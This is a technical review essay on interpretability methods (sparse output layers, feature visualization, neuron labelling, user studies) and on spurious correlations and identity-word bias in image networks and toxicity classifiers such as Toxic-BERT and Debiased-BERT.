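Here $K_w$ is the number of times word *w* appears, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the LIME weight of the *j*-th word in sentence *i*. The 30 words with the highest averages go into a word cloud. A second cloud shows the words that lower the activation most. For one feature in the film-review model, the positive cloud includes "marvel", and the negative one includes "formulaic", "lazy" and "irritating".

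This procedure uses all the sentences, including those that barely activate the feature. However, the average ignores how often a word appears. If "marvel" appears three times with weights of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06, its average is 0.20, so it would rank below an actor's surname that appears once, in an enthusiastic review, with a weight of 0.25. Averaging also discards context. BERT's features depend on the whole sentence, so "bad" may have one effect in "not bad at all" and another in "bad acting", but the word cloud combines them.

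### Features with several meanings

Both image techniques show what activates a feature most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a feature's effect on the network this covers. They removed each unit (usually called a "neuron" in this literature) from a standard ResNet-50 in turn by setting its activation to zero, and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 validation images. They then calculated how much of the total change came from the images that activated the unit most. The table gives averages for the network's last block, which produces the deep features.

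| Images included, strongest activations first | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 84.6% |

Oikarinen and Weng found that, in the dense layer, an image among the top 100 has about ten times the effect of an average image, but the other images are so numerous that they account for nearly all of the total effect. The shares could differ in a sparse layer, where each feature affects fewer classes, but a moderate activation still contributes to the score.

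Lower activations sometimes come from a different pattern rather than a fainter version of the same one. Unit 136 in the same network responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dogs. Suppose a sparse layer gives this feature a positive weight for "Siberian husky". An engineer who looks only at the top images will conclude that the network recognizes huskies by the snow around them, but the feature may be responding to the dog. Researchers call such features polysemantic, and sparse autoencoders are one attempt to replace them with features that have a single meaning. A simpler precaution is to look at images from several levels of activation. This also helps with features whose meaning varies less, such as unit 140, which responds to different kinds of bird at different levels.

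### Tests of feature visualization

Synthesized images raise a further problem because they can push a feature far beyond any activation a photograph produces. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used this gap to build networks with false visualizations. They modified a ResNet-50 by adding components that are inactive on photographs and turn on only at the extreme activations that visualization reaches. Visualizing any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same image, while the network's accuracy did not change.

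They used a different method to fool visualizations of Inception-V1, an older image network. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesized images with 99.49% accuracy, and used it to switch a unit between two behaviours. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs could then produce a visualization of a doughnut. With a further change, the visualizations could show the Mona Lisa. When the researchers did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Engineers debugging their own network have little reason to worry about such tampering, but a regulator who uses visualizations to examine a company's model might.

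The more relevant test for debugging used an unmodified Inception-V1. Geirhos and colleagues visualized the units that score each class, because it is known what those units should respond to. They fed each visualization back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations from a synthesized cat were no more like those from a photographed cat than the activations from a photographed pizza were. Similarity rose in the last third.

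Deep features lie at the end of the network, where it processes visualizations and natural images more similarly, so a visualization may still indicate the right kind of object. But the visualization activates the feature through a largely different path than natural images do. Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in simple properties such as edges, but the mismatch extends to layers that detect parts of objects. Engineers should therefore be wary of reading much into a visualization's details.

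The same paper proves that this kind of visualization can't guarantee accurate predictions of a unit's activations on other images. A perfect visualization would show the input that activates a unit most, and perhaps also the one that activates it least, but many different units can share these two extremes. For any rule a person uses to predict the other activations, some unit with the same extremes makes the rule's worst error at least as large as that of always guessing the midpoint of the activation range. The proof covers trained neural networks as well as arbitrary functions, but it concerns only the worst case, so it does not show that visualizations usually mislead.

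Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming what a unit does, and they recommend always combining them with real images. Newer methods try to keep the synthesized image closer to real ones. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and strengthens the feature in it, much like the "feature attacks" used to build Salient ImageNet, a dataset of annotated features. The method passes the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps, because the altered photographs no longer moved towards the intended bird after the researchers randomized the network's layers. *VITAL* (2025) matches the synthesized image to the statistics of real images. Participants in two user studies found the results easier to interpret, although an image that is easy to interpret can still misrepresent the feature.

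### Describing features in words

Automatic labelling describes a unit in words instead of with a picture. Many methods look for words that match the unit's top images, so they don't account for images that activate it less strongly. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations on all kinds of images. For instance, their description of unit 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

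To describe a unit, the method first builds a table of the probability that each image contains each concept. The probabilities come from the dataset's class labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates whether a text matches an image. The method then uses glm-saga, the same solver that selects features for a class, to predict the unit's activation from the concepts. Finally, a search adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would improve the prediction too little. With SigLIP, the description of a ResNet-50 unit uses fewer than five concepts on average. Each unit takes about four seconds on one GPU, so after half an hour of preparation, describing the 25 features for a class would take less than two minutes.

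Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions by having a second SigLIP model predict each unit's activations on 10,000 new images from the description alone. In ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that matches top images to words. But a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activations. They also substituted the predicted activations for the real ones inside the network. The descriptions scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the network's loss does not change and 0 means the predictions work no better than the unit's average activation.

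### Scores that reward the wrong label

Other papers report much higher accuracy for their labels, partly because they measure something easier. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical unit that responds only to pets and is tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the activating images that fit the label. Precision is the share of the images fitting the label that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

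| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a unit responds to pets, the label "animal" can score as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" can score as well on precision. People often check a label only against the images that activate a unit most, which measures recall alone. The researchers tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including correlation and IoU. AUC failed, as did the difference in average activation between images that fit the label and images that don't.

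This matters for two systems from 2026 that use generative models to test labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the 20 images that activate a unit most, crops them to the active region and groups similar crops, so that a unit can receive several labels. CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP, picks the best-matching words for each group. An image generator then draws pictures of each label, and the researchers measure what share of them activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real images do. For one unit in a smaller network, 98% of the pictures for "curly dense coat" met this threshold, compared with 26% for "small round beards".

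On ResNet-50's deep features, Ji and colleagues report an average of 86%, against 45 to 58% for earlier methods. Part of that lead comes from discarding labels that score below average. Without this step, the average is 73%. The measure is a form of precision, so the label "dog" would get a perfect score for the pet unit. The system also skips units without a clear preference for particular images. That is sensible when surveying a whole network, but a sparse layer may give a skipped unit a large weight, and the engineer then has to interpret it.

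In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model improves a unit's label by trial and error. It starts from ImageNet class names with known scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, LINE keeps the highest-scoring concept. For one unit, the process moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". On average, the language model found a better label than any in the starting list for a quarter of the units.

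The labels for ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.97, which means that a picture of the label nearly always activated the unit more than a control image did. On real images, the correlation between the label and the unit's activations was only about 0.08, though the three rival methods scored lower, between 0.03 and 0.07. Correlations from different papers are not directly comparable, since CLIP-Dissect gets 0.03 here and 0.19 in Oikarinen and Weng's test on the same layer. But the gap between 0.97 and 0.08 suggests that a label can reliably name something that activates a feature and still reveal little about how the feature usually behaves. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that when a unit has several meanings, their search may pursue only one of them.

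Human judgments give similar results. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares five labelling methods on 100 units from the end of ResNet-50. Online workers marked which images contained each labelled concept, and the researchers estimated how well those marks correlated with the unit's activations across the whole dataset. Each label was limited to a single description. The ranges below reflect two ways of combining the workers' answers.

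| Method | How it finds a label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits one concept to all activations | 0.18–0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches top images to words | 0.15–0.18 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model summarize captions of top images | 0.16–0.17 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label with the best AUC | 0.13–0.16 |
| MAIA | Has GPT-4o examine, generate and edit images | 0.12–0.13 |

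MAIA was the most elaborate method and did worst on this network. The researchers suggest that methods based on language models produce overly specific labels because they concentrate on the top images, and that the quality of these labels varies more from unit to unit. The workers also made mistakes about 13% of the time, which probably lowered all the scores. The language models in this study are old by 2026 standards, but a better model would still miss the lower activations if it were given only the top images.

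For debugging, a label is most useful as a hypothesis that the engineer can test by changing an input. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested labels this way on a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. When they used an image editor to remove a volcano from a photograph, the activation of the unit labelled "volcano" fell almost to zero. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced artefacts, so a failed test did not always mean the label was wrong. Ji and colleagues checked a label by removing the unit instead of changing the input. When they removed a ResNet-50 unit that responds to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives.

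Generated images are less reliable in specialized fields. Ji and colleagues' score fell from 84% on everyday scenes to 75% on a network trained on satellite images, because the generated images did not look much like real aerial views. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the same problem with medical images. An engineer checking a skin-lesion detector would therefore do better to show a dermatologist real images from across each feature's range of activations.

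## Whether a few features explain the model's decisions

Someone who knows what 25 features respond to still needs to know whether they account for the model's decisions. Wong and colleagues tested this in two ways, both comparing a dense and a sparse layer on the same deep features. They first deleted weights and measured the remaining accuracy. In the second test, they showed people a few features and asked them to predict which photograph the model would score higher.

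### Keeping only the strongest features

Keeping the dense layer and reading only its largest weights takes less work than fitting a sparse layer. Lenders do something similar when they give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal instead of the whole scoring formula. Such accounts are called feature-highlighting explanations, and they mislead if the omitted features matter.

To test whether a few features explain a model's decisions, Wong and colleagues kept the ten largest weights for each image class, or the five largest for text, and set the rest to zero. They then zeroed the largest weights instead and kept the rest. If a few features do explain the decisions, accuracy should stay high in the first test and drop sharply in the second.

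| Task | Dense, all | Dense, top only | Dense, rest only | Sparse, all | Sparse, top only | Sparse, rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| SST film reviews | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| Toxic comments (Toxic-BERT) | 83.33% | 55.35% | 57.87% | 82.47% | 82.33% | 50.00% |
| Places-10, standard ResNet-50 | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
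| Severe toxicity (Toxic-BERT) | 71.53% | 50.00% | 50.14% | 67.57% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Threats (Debiased-BERT) | 77.49% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 68.96% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

Guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet, 10% on Places-10 and about 50% on the text tasks.

On ImageNet, the sparse layer loses only 2.5 points of accuracy when it uses just its top ten features, and without them it is nearly useless. The dense layer loses more than 15 points in either case, so no list of ten features describes it well. The film reviews show most clearly why reading only the largest dense weights can mislead. With only its top five features, the dense layer does little better than guessing, yet removing them lowers its accuracy by just a quarter of a point. Someone who studied those five would have learned almost nothing about how the model classifies reviews, and might have been confused, since the second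 most prominent feature for positive reviews responded to negative words.

Places-10 is an exception. Its dense layer loses no accuracy when cut to ten features per class, but it also does nearly as well without those ten. Either the ten features or the other two thousand are enough for the task, so the test cannot show which of them the full model depends on. The cut-down dense layer is also six points more accurate than the sparse layer produced by the elastic net. On ImageNet, a wider ResNet with only its ten largest dense weights per class reaches 72.42%, about a point below its sparse layer. The crude method of keeping the largest weights therefore sometimes works well, though an engineer would have to run the test to find out.

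The sparse layers also fail in some cases. With five features, seven of the twelve sparse comment classifiers stay within five points of their full accuracy, two lose eight or nine points, and three (severe toxicity in Toxic-BERT, threats and identity hate in Debiased-BERT) fall to exactly 50%. One of the seven, the classifier for severe toxicity in Debiased-BERT, stays within five points only because its full accuracy is 55.86%, barely better than guessing.

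A score of exactly 50.00% on a balanced test set suggests that the classifier gives every comment the same label. This can happen even if the remaining features are informative, because deleting weights shifts all the scores. If the bias isn't readjusted, every comment may land on the same side of the threshold. Ten of the twelve dense comment classifiers also drop to 50% when only their top five features are kept, so this effect may explain some of the gap between dense and sparse layers on text. Refitting the bias after each cut would show how much of the gap it explains.

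The test's design also favours the sparse layer. When a class has 20 to 30 features, the top ten are a third to a half of them, but only half a percent of a dense layer's 2,048. Even so, the result was not guaranteed, because a sparse layer could spread its weight evenly over the features it keeps. The robust ResNet-50's sparse layer partly does this, and its accuracy falls from 59.99% to 45.82% when it is cut to ten features.

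Ranking features by weight also may not show which ones mattered most to a particular decision. In the goldfish example at the start, fins have the largest weight for "goldfish" but make the smallest contribution, because the photograph barely activates that feature. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) therefore measures sparsity by contributions. In a concept bottleneck model, each unit before the final layer is trained to detect a named concept, such as "a red head". The paper's measure, the number of contributing concepts, is how many concepts it takes to cover a chosen share of the total contribution, counting from the largest in absolute size. In the goldfish photograph the contributions are 2.00, 1.80 and 0.75, so two features cover 84%. A layer with hundreds of nonzero weights could still do well on this measure if only a few of them mattered for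 each input.

### Predicting which photograph the model prefers

The second test, unlike accuracy after deletion, measures what people can do with a few features. Wong and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet classes at random and built ten tasks per class for each layer, 2,000 in all. Each task showed five of the features that the layer uses for the class, as synthesized images with their weights on a scale from 0 to 100. The annotator then picked which of three photographs best matched these images. Annotators didn't see the class name, so they couldn't choose by knowing what the object looks like. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the class, whether or not the object was in it.

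The researchers drew the five features at random from those with a weight above 5% of the largest. To choose the photographs, they ranked the test images by the model's probability for the class and took one from the top 0.01%, one between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one between the 90th and 95th. They used the same percentiles for both layers to try to make the tasks equally hard. Five online workers attempted each task, and the researchers combined their answers by majority vote, weighted by each worker's stated confidence. The results therefore measure how well groups of five did, and a single worker might do worse.

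| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61% ± 3.09 | 63.02% ± 3.02 |
| Right photograph belonged to the class | 44.02% ± 5.02 | 72.22% ± 4.74 |
| Right photograph belonged to another class | 30.64% ± 3.65 | 57.33% ± 4.00 |

Guessing would score 33.33%. With the dense layer, annotators did no better than guessing overall, though they did better when the photograph belonged to the class. The last row matters most for debugging because it covers cases where the model preferred a photograph from a different class, and such preferences are a common source of errors. Annotators using the sparse layer's features identified the preferred photograph in 57% of those tasks.

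(The split contains a puzzle. The averages imply that the right photograph belonged to the class in fewer than two tasks out of five. But the top 0.01% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is five images, and each class has 50 images of its own, so nearly all of the top five should belong to it. The ranking may have covered a different set of images.)

The gap between 63% and 36% is large, but it mixes how well annotators understood the features with how much of the decision they saw. Five features were about 13% of the 39 that this sparse layer used per class, but only 0.24% of the dense layer's 2,048. Excluding small weights raises both shares by an unknown amount, but the dense layer's annotators almost certainly saw a much smaller part of the decision. In the deletion test on robust ImageNet models, the dense layer's accuracy drops from 61.23% to 28.99% when it keeps only its ten largest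 weights per class. If a computer with exact activations does so badly with the ten strongest features, people looking at pictures of five random ones had little chance of doing well, even if they understood every picture.

As a control to distinguish between the two explanations, a program could score the same three photographs using only the five displayed features. This would show how well a perfect reader could do. If the program also scored near 36% for the dense layer, the features would not be the cause of that score.

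A fair defence of the study is that people can take in only a few features at a time, so a model whose decisions can be explained by a few features is easier to understand. The result supports the claim that people understand a sparse layer better from a short summary, but not that a sparse layer's features are more meaningful than a dense layer's. Wong and colleagues suggest that they are, with visualizations in which the sparse layer's features for "quill" look more relevant than the dense layer's.

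People would probably do worse with a standard network, since the study used the robust ResNet-50, whose visualizations are clearer. Newer models would allow a cleaner test. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that usually represents each class by five features or fewer, so five pictures would show every feature that counts towards a class.

### Later studies with people

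*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) later compared the same kinds of layer and found no benefit from sparsity. The paper introduced a way to build concept bottleneck models without hand-labelled concepts, using glm-saga to fit the final layer. The researchers showed online workers a photograph with two explanations of the same correct prediction and asked which was more reasonable. Each explanation listed the names of the five concepts or features that had contributed most. The researchers compared the new model, which had a sparse final layer, with a dense version of it and with a standard ResNet-50 that had either a dense or a sparse final layer. Three workers judged each of the 350 images in each comparison, making 3,150 judgments in total.

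Workers preferred the concept model to the dense ResNet-50 in 64.2% of judgments and to the sparse one in 65.2%, so a sparse layer did not make the ResNet-50's explanations more convincing. Sparsity made little difference in the concept model either. The researchers had expected sparsity to matter, and they offer a plausible reason why it didn't. Dense and sparse layers often have similar top five contributors, but those five account for 60 to 70% of the decision in the sparse layer and only a few percent in the dense one. The workers saw only the contributors' names, so they could not tell how much of the decision was left out.

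In one of the paper's examples, the dense concept model classified a photograph of a toy poodle as a miniature poodle with 96% confidence. Its ten largest contributors included "long, curly hair", but also "a marshmallow" and "a person in a lab coat", and nearly all of the score came from the other 4,512 concepts. *CI-CBM* (2026), which applies concept bottlenecks to models that learn new classes in stages, reports the same pattern for an image that its dense version classified correctly. Each of the top concepts contributed little, and the rest together made up most of the score.

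Sparsity did not help when people judged whether five features sounded reasonable, but it helped a great deal in the simulation study, where they had to predict the model's decision from five features. Both results make sense if the main advantage of a sparse layer is that a short list of features covers more of the decision, while the features themselves are not much more sensible than a dense layer's. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the two studies used different networks and presented features differently.

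Showing people the whole explanation removes the problem of coverage. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave people complete linear explanations of four scene classes. Each explanation was a weighted sum of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked which concepts were present in an image, and the class with the highest score counted as their prediction of the model's answer. Another group saw example images of each class without any concepts. The study had 125 participants.

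| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images only | not tested | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Guessing would score 25%. With longer explanations, people took more time and overlooked more of the concepts, but predicted the model about as well. Concepts also had little advantage over plain examples. This is discouraging for sparse layers, because 20 to 30 features per class is near the upper end of the range tested, and the concepts here had names, while deep features are shown as pictures. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues included only images on which the explanation agreed with the model, and did not test explanations as long as a dense layer's.

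The clearest evidence that fewer features help people predict a model's output comes from outside deep learning. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a linear model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or did not. The researchers picked apartments for which the two models predicted the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed. People predicted the model's output best when they could see the weights of the two-feature model. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

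However, seeing the weights did not help people catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted participants from the apartment's odd layout. When the researchers added a note pointing out the layout, the difference essentially disappeared. Participants also did better when they had to estimate prices themselves before seeing the model. An engineer reading a sparse layer could similarly write down what a class ought to depend on before looking at the features.

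Predicting a model's decisions and finding its faults are thus separate skills, and the simulation study tested only the first. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) came closer to testing the second by measuring whether people could tell which of two models was more accurate from explanations of their predictions. The number of features had no detectable effect. In the animal-classifier study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, not because of the explanations.

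Asking people which explanation they prefer is also unreliable. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,700 judgments of explanations from three concept bottleneck models. Each explanation showed the five largest contributions. Three people judged each pair and could choose either explanation or call them equal. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs, and all three gave different answers on 12.1%. The study did not compare sparse layers with dense ones, but it suggests that a small difference in preference between two layers would be hard to detect.

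### Whether a fault in the sparse model is a fault in the original

The main objection to the method is that it debugs the wrong model. A company that runs a network with a dense output layer wants to know about that network's faults, but the engineer has examined a network with a sparse one.

The two models share a feature extractor, so anything an engineer learns about what activates a feature also applies to the original model. A large weight in the sparse layer also shows that the feature helps to predict the class in the training data. The original layer was trained on the same data and could have learned the same connection, so a finding from the sparse layer is a good hypothesis to test on the original model.

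A feature that the sparse layer uses may have a small weight or the opposite sign in the dense layer, or features that the sparse layer dropped may outweigh it there. Suppose a refit of the goldfish network produces a sparse layer that drops the fin feature and relies more on water. For "goldfish", the weights for colour, fins and water change from 1.0, 1.5 and 1.2 to 1.0, 0 and 1.6. For "lemon", they change from 1.4, −0.5 and −0.4 to 1.4, 0 and −0.5. The biases stay the same. The table gives the scores for a photograph in which the fins are clearly visible, with activations of 2.0 for colour, 1.0 for fins and 1.5 for water.

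| | Original: goldfish | Original: lemon | Sparse: goldfish | Sparse: lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph as taken | 5.10 | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.25 |
| Water painted out | 3.30 | 2.50 | 1.80 | 3.00 |

The sparse model and the original both recognize the goldfish in its tank. Without the water, the sparse model labels it a lemon, while the original still gets it right because of the fins. An engineer who tested only the sparse model would report a fault that the original does not have for this photograph. The engineer could just as easily miss a fault that the original does have, because the original may rely on a feature that the sparse layer left out, and this error is harder to notice.

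Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the two layers make the same decisions. Given their ImageNet scores, they could be right on almost exactly the same images, or they could disagree on more than half of all the images. The actual rate of disagreement is probably much nearer the low end, because the layers share their features and training data, and an engineer can measure it by running both models on the same images. Even if the layers always agreed, they might do so for different reasons. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* generated its list of concepts a second time and trained a new model on it. The new model's accuracy was 71.89%, against an average of 71.95% with the first list, but its explanations for the same images could weight the concepts quite differently.

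Direct evidence that the sparse model's features also drive the original model's decisions is encouraging but limited. The strongest evidence comes from Debiased-BERT. When "christianity" was added to toxic comments, the sparse model called 74.4% of them harmless and the original called 62.2% harmless. For images, Wong and colleagues pasted in patterns that annotators had marked as spurious, such as water for "snorkel". The sparse model changed its answer consistently, but the original did so only in some cases. In the 2023 study, the features that contributed most were similar for dense and sparse layers, which suggests that the two often use the same features, though this was a passing observation about correct predictions.

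Each finding therefore needs its own test on the original network. A quick first check is to look up the feature's weight in the original dense layer. A weight near zero or of the opposite sign is a reason to doubt the finding. Setting the feature to zero in that layer can miss a real fault, because near-duplicate features may keep the prediction the same. Counterfactual inputs are a better test. If they change the original network's answers, that network has the fault, whichever features cause it.

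The other way to meet the objection is to deploy the sparse model itself, so that the layer the engineer inspects is the one that makes the decisions. Fitting that layer loses some accuracy. On ImageNet the loss is less than two points, which may be acceptable where faults have serious consequences. For detecting threats with Debiased-BERT it is more than eight points, and there the sparse layer is more useful for suggesting possible faults to test for in the original model.

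## Finding spurious correlations with a sparse layer

Wong and colleagues looked for spurious correlations in toxic-comment classifiers and in an ImageNet network. For the comment classifiers, they read the features' word clouds and tested what they found by editing the text. For the ImageNet network, they paid online workers to describe the pattern that activated each feature.

### Identity words in Toxic-BERT

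Toxicity classifiers often treat words such as "gay" and "muslim" as signs of toxicity, a pattern the training data encourages because people frequently attack these groups online. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had people rate 1.8 million forum comments. The raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A model can therefore fit the labels better by raising its score whenever a comment contains the word "gay", but then it also flags harmless comments. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier that gave an 88% probability of being toxic to a comment praising a city where nobody judges you for being gay.

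Toxic-BERT has this fault, and its sparse layer makes it easy to see. Wong and colleagues drew word clouds for the layer's top toxicity features and counted the words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities that are not toxic in themselves. These made up 27% of the words in the sparse layer's five clouds, but only 7.5% in the ten clouds for the dense layer's features with the largest weights. At 30 words per cloud, that is about 40 identity words for the sparse layer and about 22 for the dense one.

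The lower figure covers only ten of the dense model's 768 features, so it does not mean that the dense model is less biased. The 27% also does not measure how strong the bias is, because the word clouds do not reflect how often each word occurs.

Greco and colleagues found the same fault in the same public model without a sparse layer. They estimated how much each word in a comment affected the model's output, averaged the estimates for each word across its appearances, and ranked the words. Words that referred to any of nine characteristics protected by British equality law, such as race, religion and sexual orientation, made up 23% of the most predictive words. The two percentages come from different lists, so their closeness means little. An engineer can find this fault without a sparse layer, but the sparse layer also shows which features carry the identity words and how much weight each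 feature has.

Neither method needs data with identity labels, whereas Borkan and colleagues had raters mark the groups mentioned in 450,000 comments. But researchers already knew about Toxic-BERT's bias, so this case shows only that a sparse layer can reveal a fault people are looking for.

### The reversed bias in Debiased-BERT

Debiased-BERT is a better test because it was trained to avoid this fault. The training reversed the bias instead of removing it. Identity words no longer appeared in the sparse layer as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicate a harmless comment.

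To check this, Wong and colleagues took toxic comments that the sparse model had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The sparse model then labelled 74.4% of the edited comments harmless, and the original model, with its dense layer, labelled 62.2% of them harmless. Adding one word could apparently get abuse past either model more often than not.

The three examples that Wong and colleagues print are less dramatic. Their toxicity scores fall from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45. All three comments started just above the 0.5 threshold, so these small drops were enough to change the label. If these examples are typical, the sparse model gives most toxic comments a score only slightly above the threshold. This is plausible, because a strong penalty keeps the weights small and the scores close together, but it would mean that the 74.4% partly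 reflects the model's initial uncertainty.

The full distribution of score changes would show how much the added word matters. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) examines how toxicity scores change when a text's references to identity groups change. It recommends looking at all the score changes, not only those near the threshold, because they can reveal a potential bias before it affects users.

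The experiment also lacks two controls. Wong and colleagues selected comments that the sparse model had flagged as toxic, but the original model may have labelled some of them harmless before the edit. The added word therefore changed the original model's answer from toxic to harmless in at most 62.2% of cases. Wong and colleagues also don't report the effect of adding a neutral word, such as "furniture". If that changed the label of 20% of the comments, at most the remaining 42.2 percentage points would be due to the mention of religion.

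"Christianity" may also be an unusually favourable word to add. In the toxicity classifiers that Borkan and colleagues tested, mentions of Christians were among those that raised scores least, while mentions of Black, Jewish and gay people were among those that raised them most. Debiased-BERT is a different model, but repeating the experiment with words for other groups would show how widely the reversal holds.

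It is also unclear whether the debiasing caused the reversal. Wong and colleagues attribute the method to Borkan and colleagues, whose paper mainly proposes ways to measure bias. The remedy that paper evaluates comes from earlier work, in which researchers added training comments to even out how often certain identity words appeared in toxic text. Debiased-BERT also appears to differ from Toxic-BERT in more than the debiasing. Both models came from the developer Unitary. Debiased-BERT is probably Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, whose model card describes a different network (RoBERTa, a successor to BERT) trained on different comments.

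According to the model card, this model also learned to predict which identity groups a comment mentions. That training would encourage features that respond to identity words, which the sparse layer could use. The model is biased, but the bias may come from the new data or the extra labels rather than from the attempt to remove the old bias.

One of Borkan and colleagues' measures, BNSP AUC, can also detect a reversed bias. It is the chance that a random toxic comment mentioning a group gets a higher score than a random harmless comment from the rest of the data. If identity words made toxic comments look harmless, this number would fall. For the corrected version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, it was at least 0.98 for all 20 groups reported in a test on simple artificial sentences, so correcting the original bias need not create a large opposite one. However, to use this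 measure, an engineer must choose the groups in advance and find labelled comments about them, whereas the word clouds showed the reversal without any labels.

### Shared patterns in ImageNet

Someone has to look at photographs to identify what activates a feature, because photographs contain no words to count. This is hard when the images all come from a single class, because they have too much in common. Six photographs of goldfish may all contain orange scales, fins, water and glass, and a viewer cannot tell which of these activates the feature. If three of the photographs show goldfish and three show people with snorkels, it is much more likely that water activates the feature.

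Wong and colleagues therefore showed images from two classes at a time. They used a standard ResNet-50, once with its dense layer and once with a sparse one. For each layer, they randomly selected 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature, and required the feature's weight for both classes to be more than 5% of the maximum. They then took the three images from each class that activated the feature most. Five online workers saw the six images, with the names of the classes, and answered these questions:

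- Do the images have a prominent pattern in common?
- How confident are you?
- What is the pattern?
- For each class, is the pattern part of the object or its surroundings?

The workers answered the last question separately for each class because the same pattern can be part of one object and the background of another. For example, wire mesh is part of a chain-link fence, which is an ImageNet class, but only background in a photograph of a baseball player. The researchers kept tasks that at least three workers had answered and again took a confidence-weighted vote.

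Workers identified a common pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer. They most often named colours and shapes. They also found that the network linked "snorkel" to water and "ballplayer" to chain-link fences, and judged both links spurious.

The study in which people predicted the model's choices left open whether the sparse layer's features are themselves easier to understand. This result bears on that question because every task was about a single feature, so the result doesn't depend on how much of each layer's decision a few features cover. The way the researchers chose the pairs of classes could still explain some of the gap. In a dense layer, nearly every feature has a weight for every class, so a random pair may share a feature that matters little to either class, and that feature's top images may have little in common. The sparse layer's penalty tends to remove such weak links.

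Workers judged a smaller share of the identified patterns to be spurious for the sparse layer than for the original one. Perhaps the elastic net favours features that respond to the object itself. That would help anyone who deploys the sparse model, but the original model may still rely on the background features that the sparse layer dropped.

The share of spurious patterns could also fall without any change in their number. If workers identify 500 patterns for the dense layer and 600 for the sparse one, and judge 200 spurious in each case, the share drops from 40% to 33%. This could happen if most of the additional patterns that people can recognize are parts of objects. Since the two layers also had different samples of features and classes, we can't tell from this result whether the sparse model relies less on backgrounds. Testing both models on photographs with the objects removed would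 measure this more directly.

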